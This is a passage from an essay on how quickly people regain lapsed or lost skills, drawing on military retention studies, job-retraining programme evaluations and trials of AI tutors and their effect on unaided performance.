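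*The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes several more studies of pilots. In one, commercial pilots' performance declined until about five and a half years after they had qualified, but to regain proficiency they needed only 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air. These pilots had not necessarily stopped flying, which may explain why they needed so much less retraining than the helicopter reservists. In another study, 15 naval aviators landed on a simulated aircraft carrier. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those in practice, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group.

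An experiment on instrument flying fits Murre and Chessa's argument that the fraction of the original training people save when relearning does not depend on how much they learned at first. One group had 5 practice trials and another had 10, and both returned after 120 days. The 10-trial group flew better throughout and needed more trials to regain its own earlier standard, but no more as a share of its original training. A 1972 review that Gawron cites found that people usually relearned in fewer than half the original number of trials, and that their level at the end of training best predicted how much they kept.

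A 1973 survey of Army pilots suggested that refresher training could replace continuous practice. The Army was paying pilots in desk jobs to fly enough to stay proficient. The survey indicated that it would get better pilots for less money if it excused them from flying and retrained them before they returned. This supports the idea that lost skills can be relearned when needed, but the evidence is pilots' opinions, and the policy assumes that the Army keeps flying and teaching while some of its pilots are at their desks.

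#### Handling the aircraft and following the flight

Pilots lose some flying skills faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. With the autopilot off, the pilots handled the controls while a computer showed them where to steer. When that guidance was also off, they had to work out their course from the instruments, and in the most demanding condition they had to keep track of the whole flight in their heads.

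The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of position is purely intellectual work, and that the more worrying problems appeared there. How well pilots keep these mental skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is flying.

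In spaceflight simulations that Gawron reviews, people's control of the vehicle held up fairly well for three months, but their memory for procedures was much worse after one month. Evans cites an earlier analysis of reservists recalled for the Gulf War, in which job knowledge declined mostly within six months and shooting skill mostly after ten months. People who have handed diagnosis or drafting to AI have given up mental work, so the durability of flying and shooting skills should not reassure them much. But people who forget a procedure quickly may still relearn it quickly. The combat engineers failed when they tried tasks unprepared, but passed most of them after a demonstration and some practice.

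### Whether teams recover like individuals

Crews do much skilled work, and their members have to get back into practice together. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (2024), Arthur, Naber and colleagues trained 81 students in teams of three on a computer simulation of a rescue after an oil-rig explosion. In some missions each student ran the whole rescue alone, and in others each took one role, such as helicopter pilot or boat captain. The students trained for five hours over two days and returned an average of 73 days later.

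Working alone, they had averaged 141 points out of 600 at the end of training. They scored 86 on their first solo mission back and 162 on their third. Their team scores went from 279 to 211 to 299. Solo and team scores both passed their old averages within a two-hour session, and they did not differ significantly overall in how much they fell or how fast they recovered.

The order of the missions made a large difference to team scores, however. Teams whose members each flew a solo mission first lost 35 points from their previous level, compared with 93 for teams that went straight into a joint mission. Ten minutes of extra practice does not seem to explain the difference, because flying a joint mission first did nothing for the solo scores, which fell by 54 points either way. Arthur and colleagues argue that running the whole rescue alone refreshed people's knowledge of their teammates' jobs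 as well as their own. In a joint mission, each person practised only one role.

A crew returning after a break might therefore benefit from having everyone practise all the jobs separately before working together. The experiment had only 27 teams, all with very little training, and each returned with the same three members. When an organisation has lost its staff, the people who return may never have worked together, and the results can't be used to predict how they would do.

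### Doctors who kept working

The endoscopists in the colonoscopy study stayed in their jobs throughout. Each had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, Scientific American reports, and after their clinics introduced the AI aid, they had it on some days and not on others. Their unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The study was observational, so part of the fall could come from a change in the mix of patients or in how busy the clinics were. It also covered only the first three months with the aid, too short to show whether the rate would have kept falling, levelled off or risen again as doctors got used to switching back and forth.

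Ordinary forgetting seems an unlikely explanation, because these very experienced doctors were still doing the procedure. The researchers suggest that people who use such tools continuously become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without them. If so, the doctors had mostly stopped looking as hard. They might recover within days if they lost the AI permanently, but they might never recover while they expect to get it back the next day. The comparison covers only the months around the AI's arrival, so it doesn't show which of these would happen.

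Measuring recovery would mean switching the AI off permanently in some clinics and tracking the detection rate afterwards. This would be slow for any single doctor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in one doctor's true rate from 28.4% to 22.4% with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 800 of that doctor's colonoscopies from before the drop and 800 from after it. A clinic could get an answer much sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but the pooled results would not show which doctors had recovered.

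Scientific American also describes accountants who had relied on an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to a 2018 study by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. The combat engineers and helicopter pilots also did badly on their first day, so the accountants may well have been able to relearn those tasks in a few weeks with someone to show them.

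### What the quick recoveries depended on

The engineers, infantrymen and helicopter pilots went back to an Army that was still doing the work. At Fort Leonard Wood, the instructors were reserve engineers whose unit would run such courses in a real mobilisation, with help from active-duty soldiers who taught the tasks regularly. The Army had a written list of steps for each task, so an instructor could see where a soldier went wrong. It also had dummy mines and explosives, and enough equipment for every soldier to take the test.

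The helicopter scheme began without that preparation. The Army sent each former pilot to a unit for 19 days and left the commander to devise the training. A survey found that some units offered little more than manuals to read, while others put the pilots in the copilot's seat as passengers on routine missions. These pilots had much the same background as the 47 who later passed at Fort Rucker, but they had no proper course.

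An early version of the standard course included 40 hours of lectures. The revised version replaced them with a study guide and reference books, which pilots could start on at home, and tests that let them skip whatever they still knew. Pilots completed ground school with about 20 hours of supervised self-study, and instructors spent 94% of their time on flight training. The pilots still needed 17 hours in a helicopter with an instructor.

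Thorough initial training helped most where the work was hard or there was no time to practise. Engineers who had served a full tour knew far more on arrival than those with only a few months' service, and pilots with more flying hours needed fewer hours to requalify. Initial training mattered less for simple procedures, since higher-aptitude engineers with only a few months' service caught up on the written test within five days. Those five days were only about a third of the exercise, as the soldiers also spent four days on reception and paperwork beforehand and another five preparing for deployment. The Army planned on about two weeks to refresh recent leavers, about four weeks for a longer refresher course, and up to several months to teach a soldier a new specialty.

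A hospital that wanted to retrain its radiologists in the same way would need a few colleagues who still read scans unaided, a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses, and a pass mark based on results it recorded before the software arrived. The colonoscopy clinics can aim for an adenoma detection rate of 28.4% because that rate was recorded before they started using AI.

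## Retraining adults who never had the skill

A profession can retrain former practitioners only while some remain. Once it stops teaching a skill, its youngest practitioners will retire in about 40 years, and most of the others will have left long before then. After that, everyone who takes up the skill is a beginner. Children could learn it at school and university, but an emergency may not leave time for that, so many learners would be adults trained for other jobs.

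Governments have run courses for adults without a particular skill for decades, mainly to help people who have lost their jobs find new ones. Economists usually judge these courses by participants' later earnings, which depend on employers' demand for the skill as well as on how well people learned it. Their studies also record how many people accepted an offer of training, how many finished and how many went on to do the work. Those figures are more useful for estimating how long it would take to bring back a lost skill.

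### From the offer of training to a job

The US Workforce Investment Act (WIA) of 1998 paid for job centres where people could use computers and job listings, and some also met an employment counsellor or got money for training. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes a trial of these services by the research firm Mathematica. Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica randomly assigned job seekers in 28 areas to three groups. The first could use every service, the second could see a counsellor but got no WIA money for training in the first 15 months, and the third had only the basic services. About 77% of the job seekers had no education beyond high school, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years.

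Mathematica followed them for 30 months. In the group that could use every service:

- 50% enrolled in training, whether WIA or someone else paid for it.
- 79% of those who enrolled finished at least one course.
- 60% of those who enrolled earned a credential, such as a certificate or diploma.
- 41% of those who enrolled in training for a specific occupation found a job in it.

More people were lost before training began than at any later stage. Some wanted or needed a job straight away. Others did badly on a basic skills test or had no high-school diploma, which ruled them out of WIA funding in nearly every area. Many of the areas also ran out of training money at some point.

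If a country needs 1,000 people to finish a course, and people respond as they did in this trial, it has to start about 1,266 people (1,000 / 0.79) and offer places to about 2,532 (1,266 / 0.50). The numbers are higher if it needs 1,000 people to earn a credential or to do the job.

| What the country needs | Share of starters who get that far | People who must start | Places it must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
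| 1,000 people who finish a course | 79% | 1,266 | 2,532 |
| 1,000 people with a credential | 60% | 1,667 | 3,333 |
| 1,000 people working in the occupation | 41% | 2,439 | 4,878 |

The last row assumes that every starter trains for a specific occupation. The completion rate for a single course was also probably a little lower than the reported rate, because the average trainee took 1.5 courses and finishing any one of them counted.

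Mathematica did not test whether people could do the work, so none of these shares measures competence. Some WIA trainees who never found a job in their field could probably have done the work, and some probably finished a course without being able to do it. At Fort Leonard Wood, by contrast, an instructor watched each soldier lay a mine or tie a knot.

Even though the courses and schools already existed, the typical person who completed training enrolled nearly three months after joining the study and finished about five months later. Trainees averaged almost 800 hours, so the 1,266 people who start training in the example would need about a million hours in total.

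People dropped out in similar ways from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme that paid for longer courses, of up to two years, for people who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, studied manufacturing workers from 26 states, most of whom lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Only about half of the eligible workers used the programme's main services, and 66% of those who did went into training. After four years, 51% of participants had a new credential, compared with 21% of similar workers outside the programme.

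Of the TAA participants who trained for an occupation, 37% were working in it. The share was above half for those who trained for production work, transport or the more skilled health-care jobs, and about a third for those who trained for office support or repair work. Differences in the number of vacancies are a more plausible explanation for this gap than differences in difficulty, since office skills seem unlikely to be so much harder to learn than skilled health-care work. If so, the 37% depends as much on employers' demand for workers as on the training.

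### Whether the training paid off

In the WIA trial, people who could get training money did not earn significantly more over 30 months than people who could only get counselling. But 41% of the counselling group found training elsewhere, so the two groups' training rates differed by only 9 percentage points. If training had raised each additional trainee's pay by $1,000 a quarter, the group's average would have risen by only about $90. Mathematica's estimates for the final year, from official employment records, were larger, at $105 to $199 a quarter, but still not statistically significant. The trial therefore could not show whether the training itself worked.

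Training cost about $3,200 per person in the group that could use every service, or roughly $6,400 per person who trained. Mathematica estimated that offering the training money left society about $5,000 worse off per person over the 30 months, largely because people earned less while they studied. A country retraining people in an emergency would also lose the work they would otherwise have done.

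The counselling had clearer benefits. People who could see a counsellor received on average only 27 minutes more individual help than those with basic services. Yet they were more likely to earn a credential, even when only people who enrolled in training were compared, and they earned 7% more over three years, according to the employment records. Mathematica suggests that the counsellors may have steered people towards courses that led to credentials, or supported them while they studied. Such help costs little, so it would be worth including in any attempt to retrain people quickly.

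Two studies of TAA reached very different conclusions about earnings. Schochet and colleagues matched participants with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who had also claimed unemployment benefit. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, the participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group, although they worked nearly as many weeks.

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) followed about 300,000 workers whose groups had applied to the Department of Labor for help with retraining. The department assigned each group's case to an investigator, and some investigators approved more cases than others, so workers who lost their jobs in the same industry had different chances of getting help for reasons that had little to do with them. Hyman estimated that workers who won approval gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained but earned about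 $50,000 more in total over ten years. The programme spent about $10,000 a year for two years on each worker's training, plus $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefit.

Timing may explain much of the disagreement. Many participants in Schochet and colleagues' study finished their courses during the late-2000s recession, after most of the comparison group had gone back to work. The two groups may also have differed in ways the matching missed. When the researchers compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefit, TAA appeared to raise employment by the end of the study and to have no effect on earnings. Because the result depends so much on the comparison group, it is weak evidence that training does harm. Hyman's design is more convincing, though his estimate combines the effects of training and extended benefit. He uses further evidence to argue that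 the lasting gains came from the training.

Even in Hyman's study, the yearly gain had disappeared after ten years. He thinks the new skills went out of date, and one of his reasons is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. However, the Department of Labor's *Understanding the Employment Outcomes of Trainees in the Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2013) found no clear relationship between the length of a course and people's employment four years after they lost their jobs, though people who started training early tended to do better. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) also lists speed as one of its three principles for helping workers displaced by AI.

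Both TAA studies found that people earned less at first, which is common. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) summarised more than 200 studies of programmes for job seekers. On average, the programmes had almost no effect in the short run and more positive effects two to three years after they ended. The gains were larger for programmes that built people's skills. Programmes were also more likely to show benefits in a recession, so a course finished in bad times can still be valuable.

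A delay of two or three years would be too long for many versions of the time test. But the delay is in earnings, and people may be able to do a job long before they find one that pays them well for it. If employers were waiting for trainees to qualify, most of the delay might disappear.

### Programmes that choose their trainees

Some of the best results come from sector-based programmes, which train people for particular jobs that local employers want to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations of eight such programmes, covering 6,465 people. Most participants had low incomes and no college degree. In the year after training, people offered a place earned 14% to 38% more than the control groups. Three of the evaluations followed people for five to eleven years, and in the last year recorded the gains were still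 12% to 34%.

The courses varied widely in length. Per Scholas, in New York, taught information technology for 15 weeks. Year Up gave young adults six months of classes and then placed them with employers for six months. Project Quest, in San Antonio, supported people through one to three years of community college, mostly in health care. In one evaluation, 54% of people offered a place at Per Scholas earned a relevant credential, compared with 8% of the control group.

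These programmes screened their applicants. In the largest group, applicants had to pass a drug test and read and do mathematics at a level that ranged from sixth grade to the end of high school, depending on the provider. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably put off people who weren't very keen. The evaluators assigned places at random only after this screening, so it cannot explain why the people with places did better than the control group. But the results apply to people who could pass the screening, and a country that used the same methods would have to approach many more people than it trained.

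The Chicago Fed's *Helping Dislocated Auto-Workers*, a presentation on community college studies, also links completion to previous education, especially high-school grades. The combat engineers showed a similar pattern on their written test. Choosing trainees carefully could therefore mean that fewer people need to start for the same number to finish, if there are enough suitable candidates.

Katz and colleagues think the training itself was an important part of the effect. Two providers initially placed people in jobs early but later gave them more occupational training first, and the results after the change suggest that the training helped. St. Nicks Alliance, another New York provider, followed the same general model but had little effect on earnings.

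### Learners in mid-life

People who lose a job they have held for years often have a lot to gain from retraining. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan cite their earlier finding that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s were still earning about 25% less than expected five years later. In a 2011 presentation, *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Dislocated Workers' Earnings Losses through Retraining*, Jacobson and colleagues proposed that the key to cutting such losses by at least half was two years of training in a field with high returns, though that is a long course for someone with a mortgage and children.

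In *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (2005), the three economists also compared age groups among people who had lost their jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s. Those aged 35 or over were less likely than younger people to take community college courses, but those who did saw their quarterly earnings rise by a similar amount. This suggests that many people in mid-life can learn enough to change their work, although those who chose to enrol may have been unusually confident or able.

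The TAA results were worse for older people. By the middle of the third year, the younger participants no longer earned significantly less than their comparison group, but the older ones were still behind after four years. Congress had already given workers aged 50 and over the option of a temporary wage supplement in 2002, partly because training might not pay for itself before they retired. Time to retirement matters less in an emergency, because a 55-year-old who can do the job in six months' time is as useful that year as an equally capable 25-year-old.

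None of these studies measured how quickly people learned. Laboratory studies generally find that older adults take longer to learn unfamiliar material, though related knowledge can make up part of the difference. A sensible plan would give older beginners more time and hold them to the same standard as everyone else.

### Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) later studied people from occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks. They compared people who received occupational training under the law that replaced WIA with similar people who received only job-search help. For people from the occupations most exposed to AI, training added about $1,000 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and about $3,000 by 2022 to 2024. They had records of 1.9 million periods of training, far more than any of the trials, but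 people who choose training may differ from those who receive only job-search help.

An earlier version of the paper, which the blog Marginal Revolution quoted in August 2025, attributed the gains mainly to the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. It also found that people from exposed jobs gained 29% less if they trained for work that uses a lot of AI than if they took more general training.

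These results are good news for people who need a new occupation, but less reassuring about the skills they leave behind, because most of the increase in returns came from people moving into work less exposed to AI. Someone who used to draft contracts and retrains as a nurse no longer practises drafting. If the AI then became unavailable, that person might remember enough to relearn the work quickly, but no beginner would have been learning to do it unaided in their place. The records end in 2024, so they cover little of the recent growth in what AI can do.

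### What an emergency would change

An emergency could remove many of the obstacles in these programmes. Some WIA participants turned down training because they needed a wage. A government that badly wanted a skill could pay people to learn it, as governments have done in wartime, and make sure the training money didn't run out. It could also recruit people with good school records who already had jobs, and it would have work waiting for them when they qualified. In the earlier example, the country had to offer 4,878 places to get 1,000 people into an occupation. If everyone accepted and everyone who finished got a job, it would have to offer only 1,266.

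But pay and a guaranteed job would not help everyone who struggled with the material. Per Scholas selected its applicants and trained them for a job that employers wanted to fill, yet nearly half of those it offered a place did not report a relevant credential. An emergency does not motivate everyone either, as the Army found with the infantrymen it recalled in 1991.

Teaching a lost skill would also be harder in ways that might take years to fix, even with extra money. All these programmes relied on people who already did the work. The WIA trainees mostly went to vocational schools, community colleges and employers that had courses ready. In Milwaukee, an association of employers and unions designed two- to eight-week courses around what particular firms asked for. Year Up could send its students to work in firms for six months because the firms had experienced staff doing those jobs. If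 every firm had used software for the task for 40 years, trainees would have no experienced staff to work beside, and the colleges would first have to find out what to teach and how to test it.

Most of the jobs in these studies also take much less time to learn than a profession. WIA participants often became nursing aides or drivers, while a US radiologist trains for about nine years after college. But a course in one lost skill could be much shorter than that if the learners already have the related knowledge. A hospital that needed people to read scans without software could start with its own doctors, who might be complete beginners at that task but already know anatomy.

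## What AI tutors add to the speed of learning

The retraining programmes depended on people who could do the job and had time to teach it. A hospital that wants its doctors to read scans unaided may have only one such person, or none, and an AI tutor could take over part of the teaching. In the time test, this would shorten the training. To measure by how much, researchers must test learners without the AI, because someone can do very well with an AI model's help and still learn little. Trials of this kind have produced seemingly contradictory results, as people who had used AI did better on later tests in some trials and worse in others.

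### How a tutor works on a learner

Most current AI tutors are language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, with instructions to teach. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, used a simple version that ran on two sets of instructions. A session went like this:

1. The student took a test, and the tutor received the questions the student had got wrong.
2. The tutor planned a lesson around those mistakes and explained the ideas in a text chat.
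3. It wrote practice problems on the same ideas, with an answer key.
4. It marked the student's attempts and answered questions until the hour was up.

The answer key is a weak point of AI tutors. Students taught by one small model disputed about 11% of its answers to the mathematics problems they tried, but nobody checked how often the students were right.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi. The model received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, then asked questions that led pupils to find the mistake themselves. Human tutors checked every message first and approved 76% with no more than a character or two changed. They most often stepped in because the questioning had gone on too long and pupils were getting exasperated. Pupils who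 worked with the supervised AI later answered 66.2% of first questions on the next topic correctly, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a written hint. With only 165 pupils, the gap between the AI and the human tutors could be due to chance.

A tutor also has to choose what the learner should try next. The Hechinger Report describes a trial by Angel Chung of the Wharton School and her colleagues, in which nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students took a five-month programming course with the same AI tutor. Half worked through the problems in a fixed order. For the rest, a second program set the difficulty of the next problem based on how they answered, how often they revised their code and how they used the chatbot. These students did better on the final exam, especially if they were new to the programming language. But they practised for about an hour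 per module, at least twice as long as the others, so they may have learned more without learning any faster.

### An hour of tutoring and its price

In the summer of 2026, Northcutt and colleagues gave 2,383 students, mostly aged 18 to 23, a practice version of one section of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. The students reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes. Each then spent an hour texting with an AI tutor, talking to a human tutor by video call, or watching unrelated videos. They then took a second test with new questions and no help.

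Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than students with no tutor, or one and a half to two more right answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, and the true difference probably lies between 2.2 points in the humans' favour and 1 point in the AI's. The researchers counted AI and human tutors as equivalent if that whole range stayed within about 4 points either way. By that test, the two were equivalent overall and on mathematics alone. On the verbal section, the researchers could not establish equivalence, and students with human tutors improved more on average.

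Northcutt and colleagues work for Handshake AI, which paid for the study and recruited the students through its own platform. They have published their data and code, so others can check the analysis. A bigger limitation is that no group spent the hour working through practice questions alone, so some of the 6 points may come from the practice and not from the tutor.

The mathematics section covers skills that American pupils also need for the SAT, which they take at school, so many of the students were probably refreshing things they had once known. That makes this trial more relevant to lapsed skills than it looks, but it did not separate relearning from new learning.

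The AI tutors were very cheap. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, matched the human tutors at a computing cost of less than 7 cents a session, compared with a typical rate of $75 an hour for a human. Each percentage point of improvement cost about half a cent with Gemma and $4.81 with a human, a 918-fold difference. These costs are calculated from the whole improvement between the two tests. Students with no tutor also improved, by roughly 9 points on these figures, so each point that tutoring added cost more than this. The researchers also tested each model separately without allowing for the chance that one would pass by luck. Neither problem would make the human tutors anywhere near as cheap as the AI tutors.

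The people in Mathematica's trial who trained for new jobs spent almost 800 hours training. At these prices, 800 hours with Gemma would cost about $54 per person, and 800 hours with a human tutor would cost $60,000. Any retraining programme could therefore afford one-to-one teaching with AI. But much of the cost to society in the trial came from the wages people gave up while they studied, and a cheap tutor reduces that cost only if people also learn faster.

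### What students still know a week later

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half the students could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and around 70% of those did. The researchers tested the students immediately afterwards and again after a week.

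On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access to AI scored 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the other group. This result is less reliable because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test. Leaving out everyone who admitted to it reduces the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. On a surprise test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100.

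The students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations in the same session, so access to AI increased learning by roughly a quarter. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations. Human tutoring programmes have an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations.

These gains are much smaller than people expect. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed close to the actual effect, at 3 points. People may be confident that AI would make relearning quick partly because they overestimate its effect in the same way.

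Two other trials support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils who revised for GCSE science with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual. But 31% of the 929 pupils never took the second test, and more pupils dropped out of the group without the tutor. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that adults who had used an AI assistant on a work task kept part of their advantage when they answered questions without it. The questions came immediately and were about the same task, so the trial provides little evidence about lasting skill.

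### After the AI is gone

The clearest results in the other direction come from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three short experiments. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment also used fractions, and the third used reading comprehension.

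| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers, so more weak performers may have stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without AI and gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment.

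People in the AI groups skipped more problems in all three experiments, but the difference in the second could be due to chance. The evidence that people did worse without the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily. Participants had little reason to persist, since skipping carried no penalty and their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes, so the effect might be gone by the next day.

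Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues found a similar reversal in Turkish high schools. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without it, but then 17% worse on an exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers. This version reduced the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions against treating that as a gain over having no AI. The same paper describes a physics trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues in which undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active class, at least when tested immediately.

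In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, mentioned earlier, software developers who learned a new programming library with AI help did worse on a later quiz. This is the closest of these negative results to professional work and one of the largest.

### Explanations, answers and hours of study

What people asked the AI to do may help explain why the two sets of results differ. In the second fraction experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the later problems. People who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI, and people who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%. All these groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for answers may have been less interested in fractions.

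Contractor and Reyes saw the same pattern in their students' chat logs. A handful of students had AI write the essay for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing without AI, they did no better than students who had never had it. Those who had asked AI for explanations were still slightly ahead on the test. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin's developers who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who had it do the work.

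Better evidence comes from trials in which researchers randomly choose which learners to steer towards explanations. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials. In four of them, the learners steered away from ready-made answers scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The other two showed no clear difference. These trials compare ways of using AI, so they support withholding answers but do not show that learning with AI works better than learning without it.

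Study time is probably the other part of the explanation. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and nearly all the students used them. With ordinary homework, someone using AI can finish early. They cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which those who finished their homework fastest with AI accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who took as long as everyone else scored the same as pupils without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which covers millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, also links AI to less study time and less learning, but it was not an experiment. A retraining course could avoid much of this problem by requiring a fixed number of study hours, even from people who finish the exercises early.

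Making help easy to get can even hinder learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse afterwards without it.

An instructor cannot tell from the finished work who is learning. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that a programmer who practises with AI and one who has AI do the work can hand in the same program. Yao followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and found signs that supervised contests without AI distinguish the two. A course with an AI tutor would need supervised tests without AI throughout. Otherwise, its organisers might not find out until the emergency that their trainees can't do the job.

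### Learners who leave the tutor alone

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) spent two years testing Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches pupils without giving answers, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used it with Khan Academy's practice software during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, similar to the gains from the practice software without AI, so the tutor seems to have added little.

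Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo. But the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

Building the AI into the exercises may work better than waiting for pupils to ask for help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 6,000 middle-school pupils who used mathematics software with or without AI support. Pupils with AI corrected their mistakes in fewer attempts but worked more slowly and got through fewer questions. A week later, the best results came from pupils who had AI and also had to master one type of problem before moving on. Even their gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material they had practised.

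Younger children used AI even less. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two trials of an AI reading program in elementary schools. Of the children who were supposed to use it on their own, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never did. Average use was 2 to 5 minutes a week, though the provider recommended at least 30. Adding a human tutor to encourage the children, without teaching them, raised use by 1 to 4 minutes a week but did not improve their reading. The children who did use the program tended to be the stronger pupils.

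Adults trying to keep a hospital running would have better reasons to practise than a twelve-year-old in a remedial class. The students in the more successful trials were paid volunteers. An employer could pay its trainees too, but some people would probably still need a supervisor to keep them working, even if the AI explained everything.

AI generally seems to help learning more when a teacher is also present. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a running analysis of experiments on AI and mathematics learning, which by November 2026 covered 37 studies and 6,061 people. The average gain was 0.52 standard deviations. It was 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher, 0.21 where neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 where AI replaced one. The last two estimates, from eight and four studies respectively, are too uncertain to rule out zero effect.

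The averages warrant some caution because some of the studies were small or did not assign people at random, only three tested learners after a delay, and only three involved adults outside higher education. Summaries in this field also have a poor record, and in April 2026 a journal retracted one of the most cited, on ChatGPT. Still, the low figure for replacing teachers is worrying for the relearning of lost skills, because the professions that most need an AI tutor will have few human teachers to work alongside it.

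### Hands-on skills

Trials with surgical simulators test something closer to a craft. A simulator records every movement, so a computer can measure performance in detail. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) had 70 medical students with no surgical experience practise removing a simulated brain tumour. One group had an AI tutor (not a chatbot) that measured how much they made the tumour bleed, how hard they pressed with the forceps and two aspects of how they moved their instruments. After each practice operation, it showed them videos about the things they still did like novices. They had to pass the two safety measures before moving on to the others. A second group had feedback from senior trainee surgeons who watched remotely, and a third had no feedback.

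After five short practice operations, the AI group averaged 0.14 on a computer-scored scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), compared with −0.62 for the group with human instructors and −0.56 for the group with no feedback. The AI group kept its lead in a longer, more realistic operation. But experts who rated videos of that operation without knowing who had taught the students gave the AI group 4.63 out of 7 and the instructors' group 4.40, which was not a significant difference. The human instructors had not known what the AI tutor measured, so the computer's score probably favoured the AI group. The experts' ratings are the fairer comparison, and they suggest that the AI was about as good as a remote instructor.

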